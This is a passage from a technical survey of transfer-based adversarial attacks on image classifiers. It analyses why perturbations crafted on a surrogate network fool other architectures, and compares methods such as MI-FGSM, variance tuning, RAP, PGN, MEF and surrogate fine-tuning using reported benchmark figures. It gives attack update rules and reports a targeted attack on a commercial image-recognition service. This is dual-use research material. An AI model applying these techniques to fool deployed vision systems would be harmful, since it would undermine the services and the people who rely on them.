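Gradient alignment cannot be measured for random forests, because they have no gradient. On the digits, attacks made on other models fooled them easily. One tree split on whether a pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack changed that pixel from 0 to 0.028. On the malware data, they were much more robust, since an attack that changes at most 30 features is unlikely to affect every tree. Transfer to these models depended on how widely the attack spread its changes, which the cosine does not measure.

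Alignment can be compared across architectures because one can compute R for any two differentiable models that take the same input. Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing gradient size and variability across learning algorithms, so their advice to choose a simpler surrogate can help an attacker decide between two versions of a ResNet, but not between a ResNet and a vision transformer. Their inequality shows that, to first order, a transferred attack gains no more than a direct one, but it doesn't guarantee that the transferred attack will succeed.

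### Bounds from similarity and smoothness

The first-order account relies on the gradient staying roughly the same as the input moves. In *TRS*, Yang and colleagues (2021) wanted to train groups of models that would not all be fooled by the same attack, and showed that dissimilar gradients alone do not prevent transfer. Two models' decision boundaries can zigzag side by side, so close that an example crossing one also crosses the other, even though the models' gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere.

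They therefore also require smoothness. A model is β-smooth if moving the input by a distance d changes its loss gradient by at most βd. A linear loss has β = 0. Under this assumption, they derive a lower and an upper bound on the probability that a targeted attack transfers. Both bounds depend on the cosine between the gradients, but not explicitly on architecture. The lower bound uses the cosine's smallest value over all inputs and labels, and the upper bound uses its largest.

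If the attack always fools the surrogate and neither model makes errors on clean inputs, the lower bound simplifies to

$$P(\text{transfer}) \;\ge\; \frac{c_t - c_s - \epsilon\sqrt{2 - 2S_{min}}}{c_t + \epsilon}$$

S_min is the smallest cosine. The constants c_s and c_t measure the change the attack causes in each model's loss for the chosen label, divided by the length of the gradient and adjusted for curvature. The bound uses the largest such value for the surrogate and the smallest for the target.

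The formula never guarantees any transfer, though Yang and colleagues read its rise with S_min as support for the role of alignment. Let u_s and u_t be the two gradients scaled to length 1, and δ the perturbation. Smoothness implies that c_s is at least δ·u_s and c_t is at most δ·u_t for the same input, so c_t − c_s is at most δ·(u_t − u_s). The perturbation has length at most ε, and the two unit vectors are at most √(2 − 2S_min) apart, so the numerator is never above zero. As long as the denominator is positive, the theorem's lower bound on the probability is therefore zero or negative. Allowing for failed attacks and clean errors lowers the bound further.

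The upper bound does carry information when the budget is small:

$$P(\text{transfer}) \;\le\; \frac{\xi_s + \xi_t}{\ell_{min} - \epsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{(1 + S_{max})/2}\right) - \beta\epsilon^2}$$

Here ξ_s and ξ_t are the models' average losses on clean data, ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either model gives the attacker's chosen label on any clean input, and B is a cap on the length of the gradients. Suppose the average losses sum to 0.4, ℓ_min is 10, εB is 3 and βε² is 0.5. Then at most 11% of attacks transfer if the gradients can point the same way (S_max = 1), and at most 9% if they are always perpendicular (S_max = 0), so even this large change in alignment barely moves the bound. The bound also stops applying if either model already assigns a single clean image to the chosen label, because that brings ℓ_min close to zero.

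The experiments support the role of smoothness better than the theorems do. Yang and colleagues trained groups of models on CIFAR-10 and attacked each group directly with 50 steps of PGD and a budget of 0.01 (about 2.5 pixel levels). The accuracy of a group trained only to have perpendicular gradients fell to 0.0%. Adding a penalty on the length of the gradients raised this to 15.7%, and penalising the steepest gradient near each image raised it to 50.5%. But the penalties also make each model harder to fool by itself, so not all of the improvement comes from reduced transfer.

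### When smoothness and alignment conflict

An attacker wants a surrogate that is smooth and has gradients aligned with the target's. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, found that training can improve one of these properties while damaging the other. They started from a known puzzle about adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples. It produces a better surrogate when those examples use a small budget and a worse one when they use a large budget.

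Adversarial training makes a network smoother because it penalises curvature. If a training image sits at a local minimum of the loss, the gradient there is zero, and the largest increase within a distance ε is about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\,\epsilon^2$$

where σ is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. Training against that increase pushes σ down, and pushes harder as ε grows. In the measurements, σ dropped steeply at small training budgets and then had little room to fall further. Gradient similarity to the targets declined gradually throughout. Success therefore rose while the gain in smoothness was large and fell once the loss of similarity outweighed it.

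Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of similarity to a shift in the training data. Adversarial examples differ from natural images, so a surrogate trained on them learns from a different distribution than the target did. They tested this with data augmentation on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 surrogate. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels, CutMix pastes part of one image into another, and label smoothing makes the labels slightly less certain. These methods lowered the cosine similarity with a VGG-16 target from 0.141 to between 0.035 and 0.047. With a budget of 8/255, the attack's success rate fell from 71.4% to 49.1% with mixup, 37.6% with CutMix and 44.8% with label smoothing, even at the weakest setting of each.

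Label smoothing is the most informative case because it made the surrogate smoother and still hurt transfer. Smoothness can also help transfer when alignment does not change. The next table compares surrogates trained with a penalty on the gradient of the loss, a penalty on the Jacobian (the gradients of all the logits), or sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which favours network weights whose neighbours also give a low loss. Zhang and colleagues report the cosines and the success rates separately, apparently for the same surrogates.

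| ResNet-18 surrogate | Cosine with VGG-16 | Success at 4/255 | Success at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.141 | 42.3% | 71.4% |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 0.139 | 55.6% | 93.2% |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.185 | 65.8% | 91.3% |
| SAM | 0.196 | 64.3% | 94.1% |
| SAM and Jacobian penalty | 0.219 | 70.1% | 96.6% |

The loss-gradient penalty left the cosine similarity almost unchanged but raised the success rate by 13 points at the smaller budget and 22 at the larger. This fits the theory, because the gradient at the clean image is reliable over a short distance but less so further away, unless the loss is smooth. Similarly, across the surrogates tested on VGG-16, the correlation between success and similarity fell from 0.92 at 4/255 to 0.82 at 16/255, while the correlation between success and smoothness rose from 0.61 to 0.77.

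Together, the two factors accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in success, depending on the dataset, target and budget, which makes them far more useful than either of Yang and colleagues' bounds. However, all the surrogates for a given dataset shared one architecture and differed only in training, so the result does not show that the two factors can predict the effect of switching from a ResNet to a transformer. The best balance also varied with the data. SAM beat the loss-gradient penalty in 11 of 12 untargeted comparisons on CIFAR-10 but lost 11 of 12 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

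An attacker can measure smoothness on the surrogate alone, but measuring similarity requires the target. Zhang and colleagues work around this by training several surrogates in different ways and comparing their gradients. Only SAM produced gradients that aligned better than a standard network's with those of every other kind of surrogate, and it also improved alignment with VGG-16. These comparisons give the attacker some guidance without access to the target. But Zhang and colleagues also cite a large study of attacks in real-world settings, which concluded that the factors interact so chaotically that only trial and error can identify a good surrogate.

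Plain attacks transfer poorly from vision transformers, which Naseer and colleagues blamed on the attacks. The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that the usual way of training transformers may also contribute. The standard recipe for DeiT includes both mixup and CutMix, which made ResNet-18 a worse surrogate. If training causes much of the problem, an attacker could improve a transformer as a surrogate by retraining it, without any method designed for tokens.

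The augmentation results also weaken the analogy between transfer and generalisation that Guo, Liu and colleagues used to justify transforming images during an attack. The augmentations that gave the smallest gap between training and test accuracy produced the worst surrogates. Training the surrogate on augmented data permanently changes its gradients, whereas transforming the image during an attack leaves the network unchanged, so success with one method does not imply success with the other.

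### A bound without gradients

Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, avoid gradients and consider only how often models disagree. Suppose an attack fails on the surrogate for 10% of examples, and the surrogate and target disagree on 30%. The attack can then fail on the target for at most 40%. The attacker doesn't know how much the target disagrees with the surrogate, so the bound uses the largest disagreement between any two classifiers in a set H, which contains every model that performs well on the task:

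$$\mathcal{E}_t \;\le\; \hat{\mathcal{E}}_s + \sup_{h,h' \in H} \hat{D}(h, h') + \Omega$$

Here 𝓔_t and 𝓔̂_s are the attack's error rates on the target and the surrogate, D̂ is the measured rate of disagreement on the adversarial examples, and Ω is a small term that accounts for estimating these rates from a sample. The only assumption about the models is that both belong to H, which can include any architecture.

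That generality makes the bound loose, because it cannot exceed the attack's success rate on the most resistant classifier in H. Zhao and colleagues' attack, built from this idea, made an ordinary ResNet-50 output the chosen label for 98.3% of images, but succeeded only 0.85% of the time on one adversarially trained ResNet-50. The two networks must therefore disagree on at least 97.5% of the adversarial examples. If H contains both, the guaranteed success rate on any target is at most 0.85%. Excluding robust models from H would tighten the bound, but the bound would no longer apply to them.

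The bound still led to a useful method, M3D. It trains an image generator to fool two surrogates, while training the surrogates to disagree about the adversarial examples and still classify clean images correctly. On four ordinary ImageNet networks, the average targeted success rate was 77.6% with one fixed ResNet-50 surrogate and 80.4% with two trainable ones. Making the two disagree raised it to 93.6%. So the quantity in the bound's second term was worth reducing, even though its size guarantees very little. The theorem does not guarantee M3D's results, because two ResNet-50s may not come close to the largest disagreement among all good classifiers.

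### Features that models share

None of these accounts explains why separately trained networks have aligned gradients. On CIFAR-10, the measured cosine between the gradients of ResNet-18 and VGG-16 is 0.141, far above the absolute value of about 0.02 typical of two random directions in the 3,072-dimensional input space.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the similarity to the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, with labels y of +1 and −1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for each image:

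$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Useful features that fail the second condition are called non-robust. Suppose photographs of dogs contain a faint pattern two levels strong, and photographs of cats contain its reverse. A network can detect the pattern by averaging over thousands of pixels, but a person can't see it. An attacker allowed to change each pixel by up to 16 levels can replace the pattern with its reverse. The pattern helps any network trained on these photographs tell dogs from cats, so many would learn to use it and be fooled by the same perturbation.

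To test whether such features are real, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 image slightly until a standard network assigned it a new label, then trained a new network on the altered images with those new labels. To a person, this training set looks entirely mislabelled, with pictures of dogs marked as cats. The new network nevertheless classified ordinary, unaltered test images with good accuracy. The perturbations must therefore have contained information that also predicts the correct labels of real images, rather than exploiting only quirks of the first network.

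In a related experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built one training set that kept mainly the features used by a robust network, and another that kept those used by a standard network. Ordinary training on the first set produced a fairly robust classifier, while training on the second produced an accurate one with almost no robustness. The results were the same when the new classifier had a different architecture from the network used to build the set, so the difference in robustness came from the data and did not depend on one kind of network.

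Shared features cannot account for every adversarial example. Nakkiran, cited by Ilyas and colleagues, constructed examples that do not use non-robust features, and a new network cannot learn to classify real images from them. The claim that people cannot perceive non-robust features may also be too strong. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images. For most of the images tested, their accuracy was well above chance.

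This is the best explanation of why attacks transfer between architectures at all, but it is the least useful for predicting how often they do. It provides no bound on the success rate and no way to tell which features a particular surrogate and target share. It is compatible with architecture-specific methods, since the Skip Gradient Method may be one way to favour shared features. The explanation concerns features of the input, and two networks can use the same pattern in an image but encode it differently in their internal activations, so it does not imply that a perturbation of those activations would transfer.

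## Methods that treat the attack as a training problem

An attacker who cannot examine the target cannot tell which features it shares with the surrogate. People who train neural networks have a similar problem, since they need a network to work on images they have never seen. Many transfer attacks therefore borrow techniques that help training to generalise. Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, credit the comparison to the 2019 paper behind the Scale-Invariant Method. Training adjusts the weights θ to lower the average loss over n labelled images. An attack adjusts the perturbation δ to raise the average loss over m surrogate models:

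$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(f_\theta(x_i), y_i), \qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} J(f_j(x+\delta), y)$$

| Training a network | Making an adversarial example |
|---|---|
| Weights | Perturbation |
| Training images | Surrogate models |
| Test images | Unseen target models |
| Overfitting the training images | Fooling only the surrogate |
| Flat minimum of the loss over weights | Flat maximum of the loss over inputs |
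| Augmenting the data | Transforming the image before the surrogate processes it |
| Collecting more data | Attacking more surrogates |

The comparison is weakest on sample size. An ImageNet classifier learns from more than a million photographs, but most transfer attacks use only one surrogate (m = 1). Examples made on that surrogate still often fool other networks, whereas a network trained on one photograph would be useless on any other. Networks trained for the same task must therefore resemble one another far more than photographs do.

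Wang and He treat an iterated attack as stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm. In training, each step uses a random batch of images, and momentum smooths out the resulting noise. The attack lacks this noise because it uses the same model at every step. An attacker who wants variation to average over has to create it from nearby inputs or altered copies of the surrogate.

Standard generalisation guarantees also assume that training and test images come from the same distribution. But attackers choose surrogate models for convenience, and using a ResNet to attack a vision transformer is more like training on photographs and testing on drawings.

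### Momentum and the size of each step

Momentum was the first technique that attackers took from training. NI-FGSM, a refinement from the same 2019 paper, computes the gradient at x_t + α·μ·g_t, the point to which the accumulated momentum would carry the image, instead of at x_t. In Wang and He's tests, with Inception v3 as surrogate and Inception v4 as target, NI-FGSM succeeded 51.7% of the time, compared with 43.6% for MI-FGSM.

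Running an attack for longer can make it transfer less. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (Tao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that when I-FGSM was run on ResNet-50 to attack Inception v3, its success rate fell from 37.1% with two steps to 15.5% with twenty. Two steps of I-FGSM did about as well as ten steps of MI-FGSM, which reached 36.3% on the same pair. In training, the standard remedy is early stopping, which ends the run when performance on held-out data starts to fall. An attacker could likewise hold out a second network and stop when the success rate against it starts to fall.

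Tao and colleagues blame the decline on the sign operation. The sign of a number is the number divided by its size, so I-FGSM amounts to ordinary gradient ascent with a step size of α/|g_i| for pixel i. As a pixel approaches its best value, its gradient shrinks and this step size grows, so the pixel overshoots and moves back and forth. Convergence proofs for gradient methods usually require step sizes that shrink. The proposed remedy, monotonically decreasing coordinate-wise step sizes (MDCS), never lets a pixel's step size increase:

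$$d_{t,i} = \min\left(\frac{1}{|g_{t+1,i}|},\; d_{t-1,i}\right), \qquad x_{t+1,i} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_{t,i} + \alpha_t\, d_{t,i}\, g_{t+1,i}\}$$

Here g is the momentum from MI-FGSM, and d starts at 1. Suppose a pixel's momentum is 2, 0.5 and −0.4 at three successive steps. MI-FGSM moves the pixel by α, α and −α. MDCS sets d to 0.5 at the first step and keeps it there, so with a constant α the moves are α, 0.25α and −0.2α.

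With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, MDCS raised MI-FGSM's average success rate on three other convolutional networks from 49.6% to 56.3%, but only from 20.7% to 22.5% on three transformers and hybrids. Some of this gain may come from larger steps, because Tao and colleagues multiplied the usual step size by a factor between 2 and 4, which they chose by search, but ran the competing attacks at their standard settings. They also added MDCS to attacks on models that match images with captions. With ALBEF as the surrogate, it raised one attack's success rate against a version of CLIP from 54.2% to 60.3%.

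MDCS provably converges to the surrogate's maximum loss at a rate of 1/√T if that loss is concave. In the training analogy, this is a result about training loss, not generalisation. I-FGSM already fools its surrogate almost every time, so faster progress on the surrogate can't explain better transfer.

### Variance tuning

Wang and He get the missing variation from the surroundings of the current image. They define the gradient variance at x as the average gradient at N nearby points minus the gradient at x itself:

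$$V(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J(x + r_i, y) - \nabla_x J(x, y)$$

The attack adds the value from the previous step to the current gradient before updating the momentum:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y) + V(x_{t-1})}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y) + V(x_{t-1})\|_1}$$

They use 20 random points, each up to 24 levels away per pixel, which is one and a half times the perturbation budget.

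V can be negative, so it is not a variance in the statistical sense. If a pixel's gradient at the previous step was 0.9 and its average over nearby points was 0.2, V is −0.7. If the gradient is now 0.5, the corrected value is −0.2 and, ignoring momentum, the pixel moves in the opposite direction. When the gradient changes little between steps, adding V nearly cancels it and leaves the average over nearby points, so variance tuning is close to replacing each gradient with a local average.

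With Inception v3 as the surrogate, variance tuning raised MI-FGSM's average success rate from 40.6% to 66.7% on three undefended networks, and from 10.7% to 27.2% on three adversarially trained ones. Each attack step computes 21 gradients instead of one.

### Flat maxima

Research on training has linked flat minima, where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly, to good performance on new data. The corresponding claim for attacks is that an adversarial example transfers better when the surrogate's loss also stays high for nearby inputs.

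Suppose the surrogate's loss has two peaks, with shapes 10 − 20d² and 8 − d², where d is the distance from the top of each peak. An ordinary attack favors the first because it is higher. Now suppose the target's loss has the same two peaks, each shifted by 0.5. The target's loss is then 10 − 5 = 5 at the surrogate's first peak and 8 − 0.25 = 7.75 at its second. The second, broader peak is the better choice whenever the shift exceeds about 0.32.

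The attacker sees only the surrogate and needs a measure that ranks the broad peak higher. The methods differ in the measure they use. The table applies simplified versions of these measures to points within 0.5 of each peak:

| Measure | Sharp peak | Broad peak |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the top (ordinary attacks) | 10 | 8 |
| Average loss (close to variance tuning) | 8.33 | 7.92 |
| Lowest loss | 5 | 7.75 |
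| Loss at the top minus 0.2 times the steepest slope | 6 | 7.8 |
| Average loss minus its standard deviation | 6.84 | 7.84 |

Averaging over this neighbourhood still favours the sharp peak. If the neighbourhood extends to a distance of 1, the averages become 3.33 for the sharp peak and 7.67 for the broad one, so a wide enough average also favours the broad peak.

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, maximise the lowest loss nearby. At each step, their method (RAP) first looks for the change n that most weakens the adversarial example, and then improves the example at that weakened point:

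$$\max_{\|x^{adv}-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \min_{\|n\|_\infty \le \epsilon_n} J(x^{adv} + n, y)$$

The inner search starts from n = 0 and repeats n ← n − α_n·sign(∇J(x^adv + n, y)). The outer update then takes the usual signed step using the gradient at x^adv + n, but n is not added to the final image. With ε_n at 16/255 and steps of 2/255, the inner search computes eight gradients, so each outer step needs nine. Qin and colleagues ran 400 outer steps. They found the inner search wasteful while the example is still weak, so a late-start version runs the ordinary attack for the first 100 steps.

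RAP raised MI-FGSM's average success rate by 16.3 points across the twelve surrogate-target pairs among four convolutional networks. The average gain was only about one point when Qin and colleagues added it to I-FGSM with VGG-16 as the surrogate. Late-start RAP also improved an attack that already combined momentum with several image transformations, raising its success rate from 45.5% to 60.2% when transferring from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16. In a targeted test against Google's image-recognition service, the same addition raised the number of successes from 232 to 342 out of 500 images. An attack counted as successful if the chosen label was among the ten that the service returned.

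RAP also had a higher targeted success rate than a combination of two methods that rely on the surrogate's architecture, linear backpropagation and the Skip Gradient Method. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and momentum and resizing in both attacks, RAP averaged 52.9% on three convolutional networks, compared with 19.8% for the combination. However, RAP used about nine times as many gradients per step, so the comparison does not show which is better for the same amount of computation.

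### Penalising slopes and variation

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, subtract a penalty for the steepest slope near the adversarial example:

$$\max_{\|x^{adv}-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\Big[J(x^{adv}, y) - \lambda \max_{x' \in B_\zeta(x^{adv})} \|\nabla_{x'} J(x', y)\|_2\Big]$$

where B_ζ(x^adv) is the set of points within ζ of the example. Finding the steepest of these points is impractical, so their method, Penalizing Gradient Norm (PGN), uses random ones. At a random point x′, the gradient of the penalised loss contains second derivatives, which are expensive to compute. PGN estimates them from two ordinary gradients. It computes g′ at x′, takes a small step of size α downhill, computes a second gradient g* there, and uses the difference between the two as a measure of curvature. The penalised gradient then becomes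 a weighted average:

$$g' + \frac{\lambda}{\alpha}(g^* - g') = (1-\delta)\,g' + \delta\,g^*, \qquad \delta = \frac{\lambda}{\alpha}$$

A value of δ = 0.5 worked best. In a test with I-FGSM without the penalty, the average success rate on four other networks was 30.1%, and attacking 1,000 images took 52 seconds. With exact second derivatives, the rate rose to 40.5% and the time to 470 seconds. With the estimate, the rate was 39.2% and the time was 96 seconds.

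At each step, the full attack averages over 20 random points within 48 pixel levels of the current image, so it needs 40 gradients per step. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, PGN's average success rate on three undefended networks was 87.1%, compared with 80.1% for RAP, 70.1% for variance tuning and 48.6% for MI-FGSM. PGN used 400 gradients per image, while RAP used more than 3,000 at the settings Ge and colleagues gave it.

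Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, combine several of these measures in a method that they later renamed Maximin Expected Flatness (MEF). The attack samples 20 points x_i near the adversarial example and moves each one slightly to make the objective worse. It then improves the example to raise the average loss E(J) at those points and lower its standard deviation σ(J):

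$$\max_{\|x^{adv}-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \min_{x_i' \in B_\gamma(x_i)} \big[E(J) - \lambda\,\sigma(J)\big]$$

The sampled points lie up to 32 levels from the current image, and the inner move is at most γ = 2.4 levels. Working out the direction of that move would normally take another gradient for each point. MEF instead guesses it from the gradients of the two previous steps:

$$x_{t,i}' = x_{t,i} - \gamma \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t-2,i} - g_{t-1,i})$$

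It therefore needs 20 gradients per step, half as many as PGN.

Qiu and colleagues prove that PGN is a special case of their method when the neighbourhood is small and the inner move is zero. If the loss is nearly linear and each pixel receives uniform noise of up to ξ, the standard deviation of the loss is ξ/√3 times the length of the gradient, so penalising either also penalises the other. In practice ξ is 32 levels, and the loss is unlikely to be linear over that distance.

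The value of λ is another reason to doubt that the standard deviation matters much. The paper gives it as α/T, or about 0.0006 when pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a standard deviation of 1 would lower the objective by only 0.0006. If the experiments used that value, MEF did little more than maximise the average loss at points slightly worse than random ones.

MEF still works very well. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it averaged 81.6% on the four transformers and hybrids, compared with 67.3% for PGN and 22.8% for MI-FGSM.

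### Does flatness cause transfer?

When Ge and colleagues added only the gradient penalty to I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, the attacks' average success rates over seven black-box models rose by 5.3 and 7.2 points, respectively. They treat this as strong support for the hypothesis that flatness makes examples transfer. Success rates alone can't establish whether it does, however, and they acknowledge that the hypothesis lacks a theoretical explanation.

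The full PGN attack gained far more, with an average success rate of 72.8% over the six other networks in the main comparison, compared with 33.6% for MI-FGSM. Most of the 39-point difference therefore seems to come from averaging over random points. Results for two other attacks in the benchmark of Wang and colleagues support this. GNP uses a similar penalty without averaging over random neighbours, and reached 30.1% on the four transformers and hybrids, about 7 points above MI-FGSM. GRA averages over neighbours without a flatness penalty, although it also takes smaller steps where the gradient's sign keeps changing. It reached 63.0%, close to PGN's 67.3%.

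One interpretation is that averaging cancels the parts of the gradient specific to the surrogate, and that the attack ends up in a flat region only as a by-product. But the average of the gradients around a point is also the gradient of the average loss there, so an attack that follows it climbs a smoothed version of the loss, in which narrow peaks disappear. Averaging is therefore also a way of looking for broad peaks, and these comparisons can't fully separate the two explanations.

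Direct measurements of flatness don't separate them either. Qin et al. and Ge et al. plotted the surrogate's loss around finished adversarial examples and found it flatter with their methods. But they moved the images in random directions. With more than 100,000 pixel values, a random direction will mostly miss the few directions in which the loss may be steepest. Qiu et al. supported their definition of a flat maximum with a rank correlation, which also leaves the cause open. A better test would generate many perturbations that fool the surrogate equally well, using the same number of gradients for each, and check whether the flatter ones transfer more often.

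*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) provides some of the missing theory. It bounds the gap between an attack's performance on the surrogates and on the target by the sum of a sharpness term and a term for how much the models differ. A flat peak reduces only the first term, and the target may have no such peak. This fits the earlier finding that label smoothing made a surrogate smoother but worse for transfer. The paper's method, DRAP, therefore selects a diverse set of surrogates and computes a separate reverse perturbation for each.

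The evidence supports a limited version of the hypothesis. Flatness probably helps, but only to the extent that the target's loss resembles the surrogate's. The gain is perhaps five to ten points when the attacker adds flatness through a gradient penalty alone.

### Altering the surrogate's weights

RAP's motivation was that an example at a flat maximum should survive small changes to the surrogate's weights. An attacker can also make such changes directly and attack the results. Large geometric vicinity (LGV) continues to train the surrogate with a high learning rate, so that the weights keep moving instead of settling. It saves copies along the way and attacks them one at a time in random order:

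$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y; \theta_{k(t)}))\}$$

where θ_k(t) are the weights of the copy used at step t. This brings the attack closer to real stochastic gradient descent, because successive steps use different models. Once the copies exist, each step needs only one gradient.

The More Bayesian Attack (MBA) chooses its copies in a more principled way. Bayesian statistics treats the weights as uncertain and assigns them a posterior distribution, in which weights that explain the training data well are more probable. MBA estimates this distribution in a single run of fine-tuning, samples M sets of weights from it and maximises the average loss:

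$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} J(x+\delta, y; \theta_k), \qquad \theta_k \sim p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})$$

where 𝒟 is the training data.

On the benchmark's four transformers and hybrids, LGV had an average success rate of 44.6% and MBA 71.0%. Wang and colleagues list both among attacks generated on four convolutional networks at once. But LGV fooled one of those four, Inception v3, only 80.6% of the time, which suggests that it used ResNet-50 alone. If MBA also used only ResNet-50, its 71.0% is striking, because an attack generated on all four networks averaged only 54.4%.

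Ghost Networks creates variants of a model without retraining, by randomly switching off units and disturbing the skip connections, but it did worse than every other ensemble method in the benchmark. Wang and colleagues attribute this to too little diversity among the variants.

### Reshaping one surrogate

Other methods change the surrogate to improve its gradients. Adversarial Weight Tuning (AWT) uses the adversarial examples themselves to adjust the surrogate's weights, aiming to make the model smoother and the maxima flatter. RAP and PGN look for flat regions of a fixed loss surface, whereas AWT also changes the surface. Smoothing the surrogate risks making it less like the target, as happened with some of the training methods discussed earlier. In the benchmark, AWT averaged 74.5% on the transformers and hybrids, so it evidently preserved enough similarity for attacks to transfer.

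Distribution Relevant Attack (DRA) fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images. It adds a second term to the ordinary classification loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[J(f_\theta(x), y) + \lambda\, D\big(\nabla_x \log p_\theta(y \mid x),\; \nabla_x \log p(x \mid y)\big)\Big]$$

Here D is a distance and λ sets its weight. The first gradient is the direction that makes the network more confident in the label y. The second is the direction in which real images of class y become more common. If the two directions match, an attack that lowers the network's confidence also moves the image away from real examples of its class. The Intrinsic Adversarial Attack uses the same idea but doesn't retrain the weights.

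DRA had the highest average success rate of any attack that Wang and colleagues classed as model-related. It succeeded 82.0% of the time on the transformers and hybrids and 70.8% on an adversarially trained target, where no other attack in the class exceeded 50.5%. These results are consistent with the idea that an image far from its class is hard for any network to classify correctly, including a robust one. They also suggest that retraining a ResNet can make up for much of the difference between architectures, although DRA needs labelled images that resemble the target's training data.

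### Attacking several networks

In the training analogy, the direct answer to having a single surrogate is to get more of them. An ensemble attack can combine K networks by averaging their predicted probabilities, their logits or their losses. With weights w_k that sum to 1, the logit version maximises

$$J\left(\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, l_k(x^{adv})\Big),\; y\right)$$

where l_k is the vector of logits from network k.

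Averaging the networks' losses, probabilities or logits spreads the attack's effort differently. In an example with two networks and two classes, the first network still gives the right label, with a logit 4 higher than the wrong label's, and the second is already fooled, with the right label's logit 10 lower. Each network's share of the effort is proportional to how fast the objective rises as that network's logits move further toward the wrong label. Averaging the losses puts about 98% of the effort on the second network, even though that network is already fooled. Averaging the probabilities puts more than 99% on the first, and averaging the logits divides the effort equally.

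Adding surrogates helps even when the attack is already strong. Ge and colleagues compared attacks on Inception v3 alone with attacks on three networks of the Inception family. With three surrogates, the average success rate on three adversarially trained networks rose from 18.5% to 32.1% for MI-FGSM and from 58.5% to 84.7% for PGN. A more effective attack on one surrogate can still beat a simple attack on several. On the undefended ResNet-101, PGN with one surrogate reached 81.2%, compared with 66.8% for MI-FGSM with three, although PGN computed 40 gradients per step and MI-FGSM computed three.

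The Common Weakness Attack (CWA) applies the flatness argument to ensembles. If a network's loss has the form h − cd², as in the two-peak example, the attacker can shrink the cd² term by choosing a peak with a smaller curvature c or by reducing the distance d between the peaks of different networks. CWA has one component for each. To find flatter peaks, it applies sharpness-aware minimisation to the input instead of the weights. To encourage the peaks of different networks to lie close together, it makes the networks' gradients point in similar directions.

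CWA did worse than simple averaging in the benchmark, despite its attractive reasoning. Its average over all 13 models and defences was 59.7%, compared with 66.8% for simple averaging. Of the four methods tested that adapt the networks' weights or regularise their gradients, only AdaEA beat the plain ensemble, by 0.3 points. This barely supports Wang and colleagues' conclusion that such methods outperform plain ensembles. All four methods used ten steps and the same four convolutional networks, so the results may not hold for longer attacks or more varied ensembles.

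### What the attacker must have

None of the methods in the table below needs a particular component inside the surrogate, but they differ greatly in what else they demand. The number of gradients is for one step of the attack, with each method's usual settings:

| Method | Gradients per step | Labelled images for training | Changes to the surrogate | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, with or without MDCS | 1 | No | None | One |
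| Variance tuning | 21 | No | None | One |
| RAP | 9 | No | None | One |
| PGN | 40 | No | None | One |
| MEF | 20 | No | None | One |
| LGV | 1 | Yes | Further training | Copies of one |
| MBA | 1 per copy | Yes | Fine-tuning | Copies of one |
| AWT | At least 1, plus weight updates | No | Tuning on adversarial examples | One |
| DRA | 1 | Yes | Fine-tuning | One |
| Logit averaging | 1 per network | No | None | Several |
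| CWA | More than 1 per network | No | None | Several |

The compute needed for retraining doesn't rise with the number of images attacked. For thousands of images, fine-tuning a surrogate once with DRA may take less compute than PGN, which computes 40 gradients at every step for each image. For a handful of images, PGN probably takes less.

Variance tuning, RAP, PGN and MEF also assume that the original label is correct at every point where they evaluate the surrogate. These points are up to 24, 16, 48 and about 34 levels from the current image, respectively. A photograph with that much noise is usually still recognisable, but other kinds of data may have no comparable range within which every small change keeps the label.

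## How much of each method's gain survives a change of architecture

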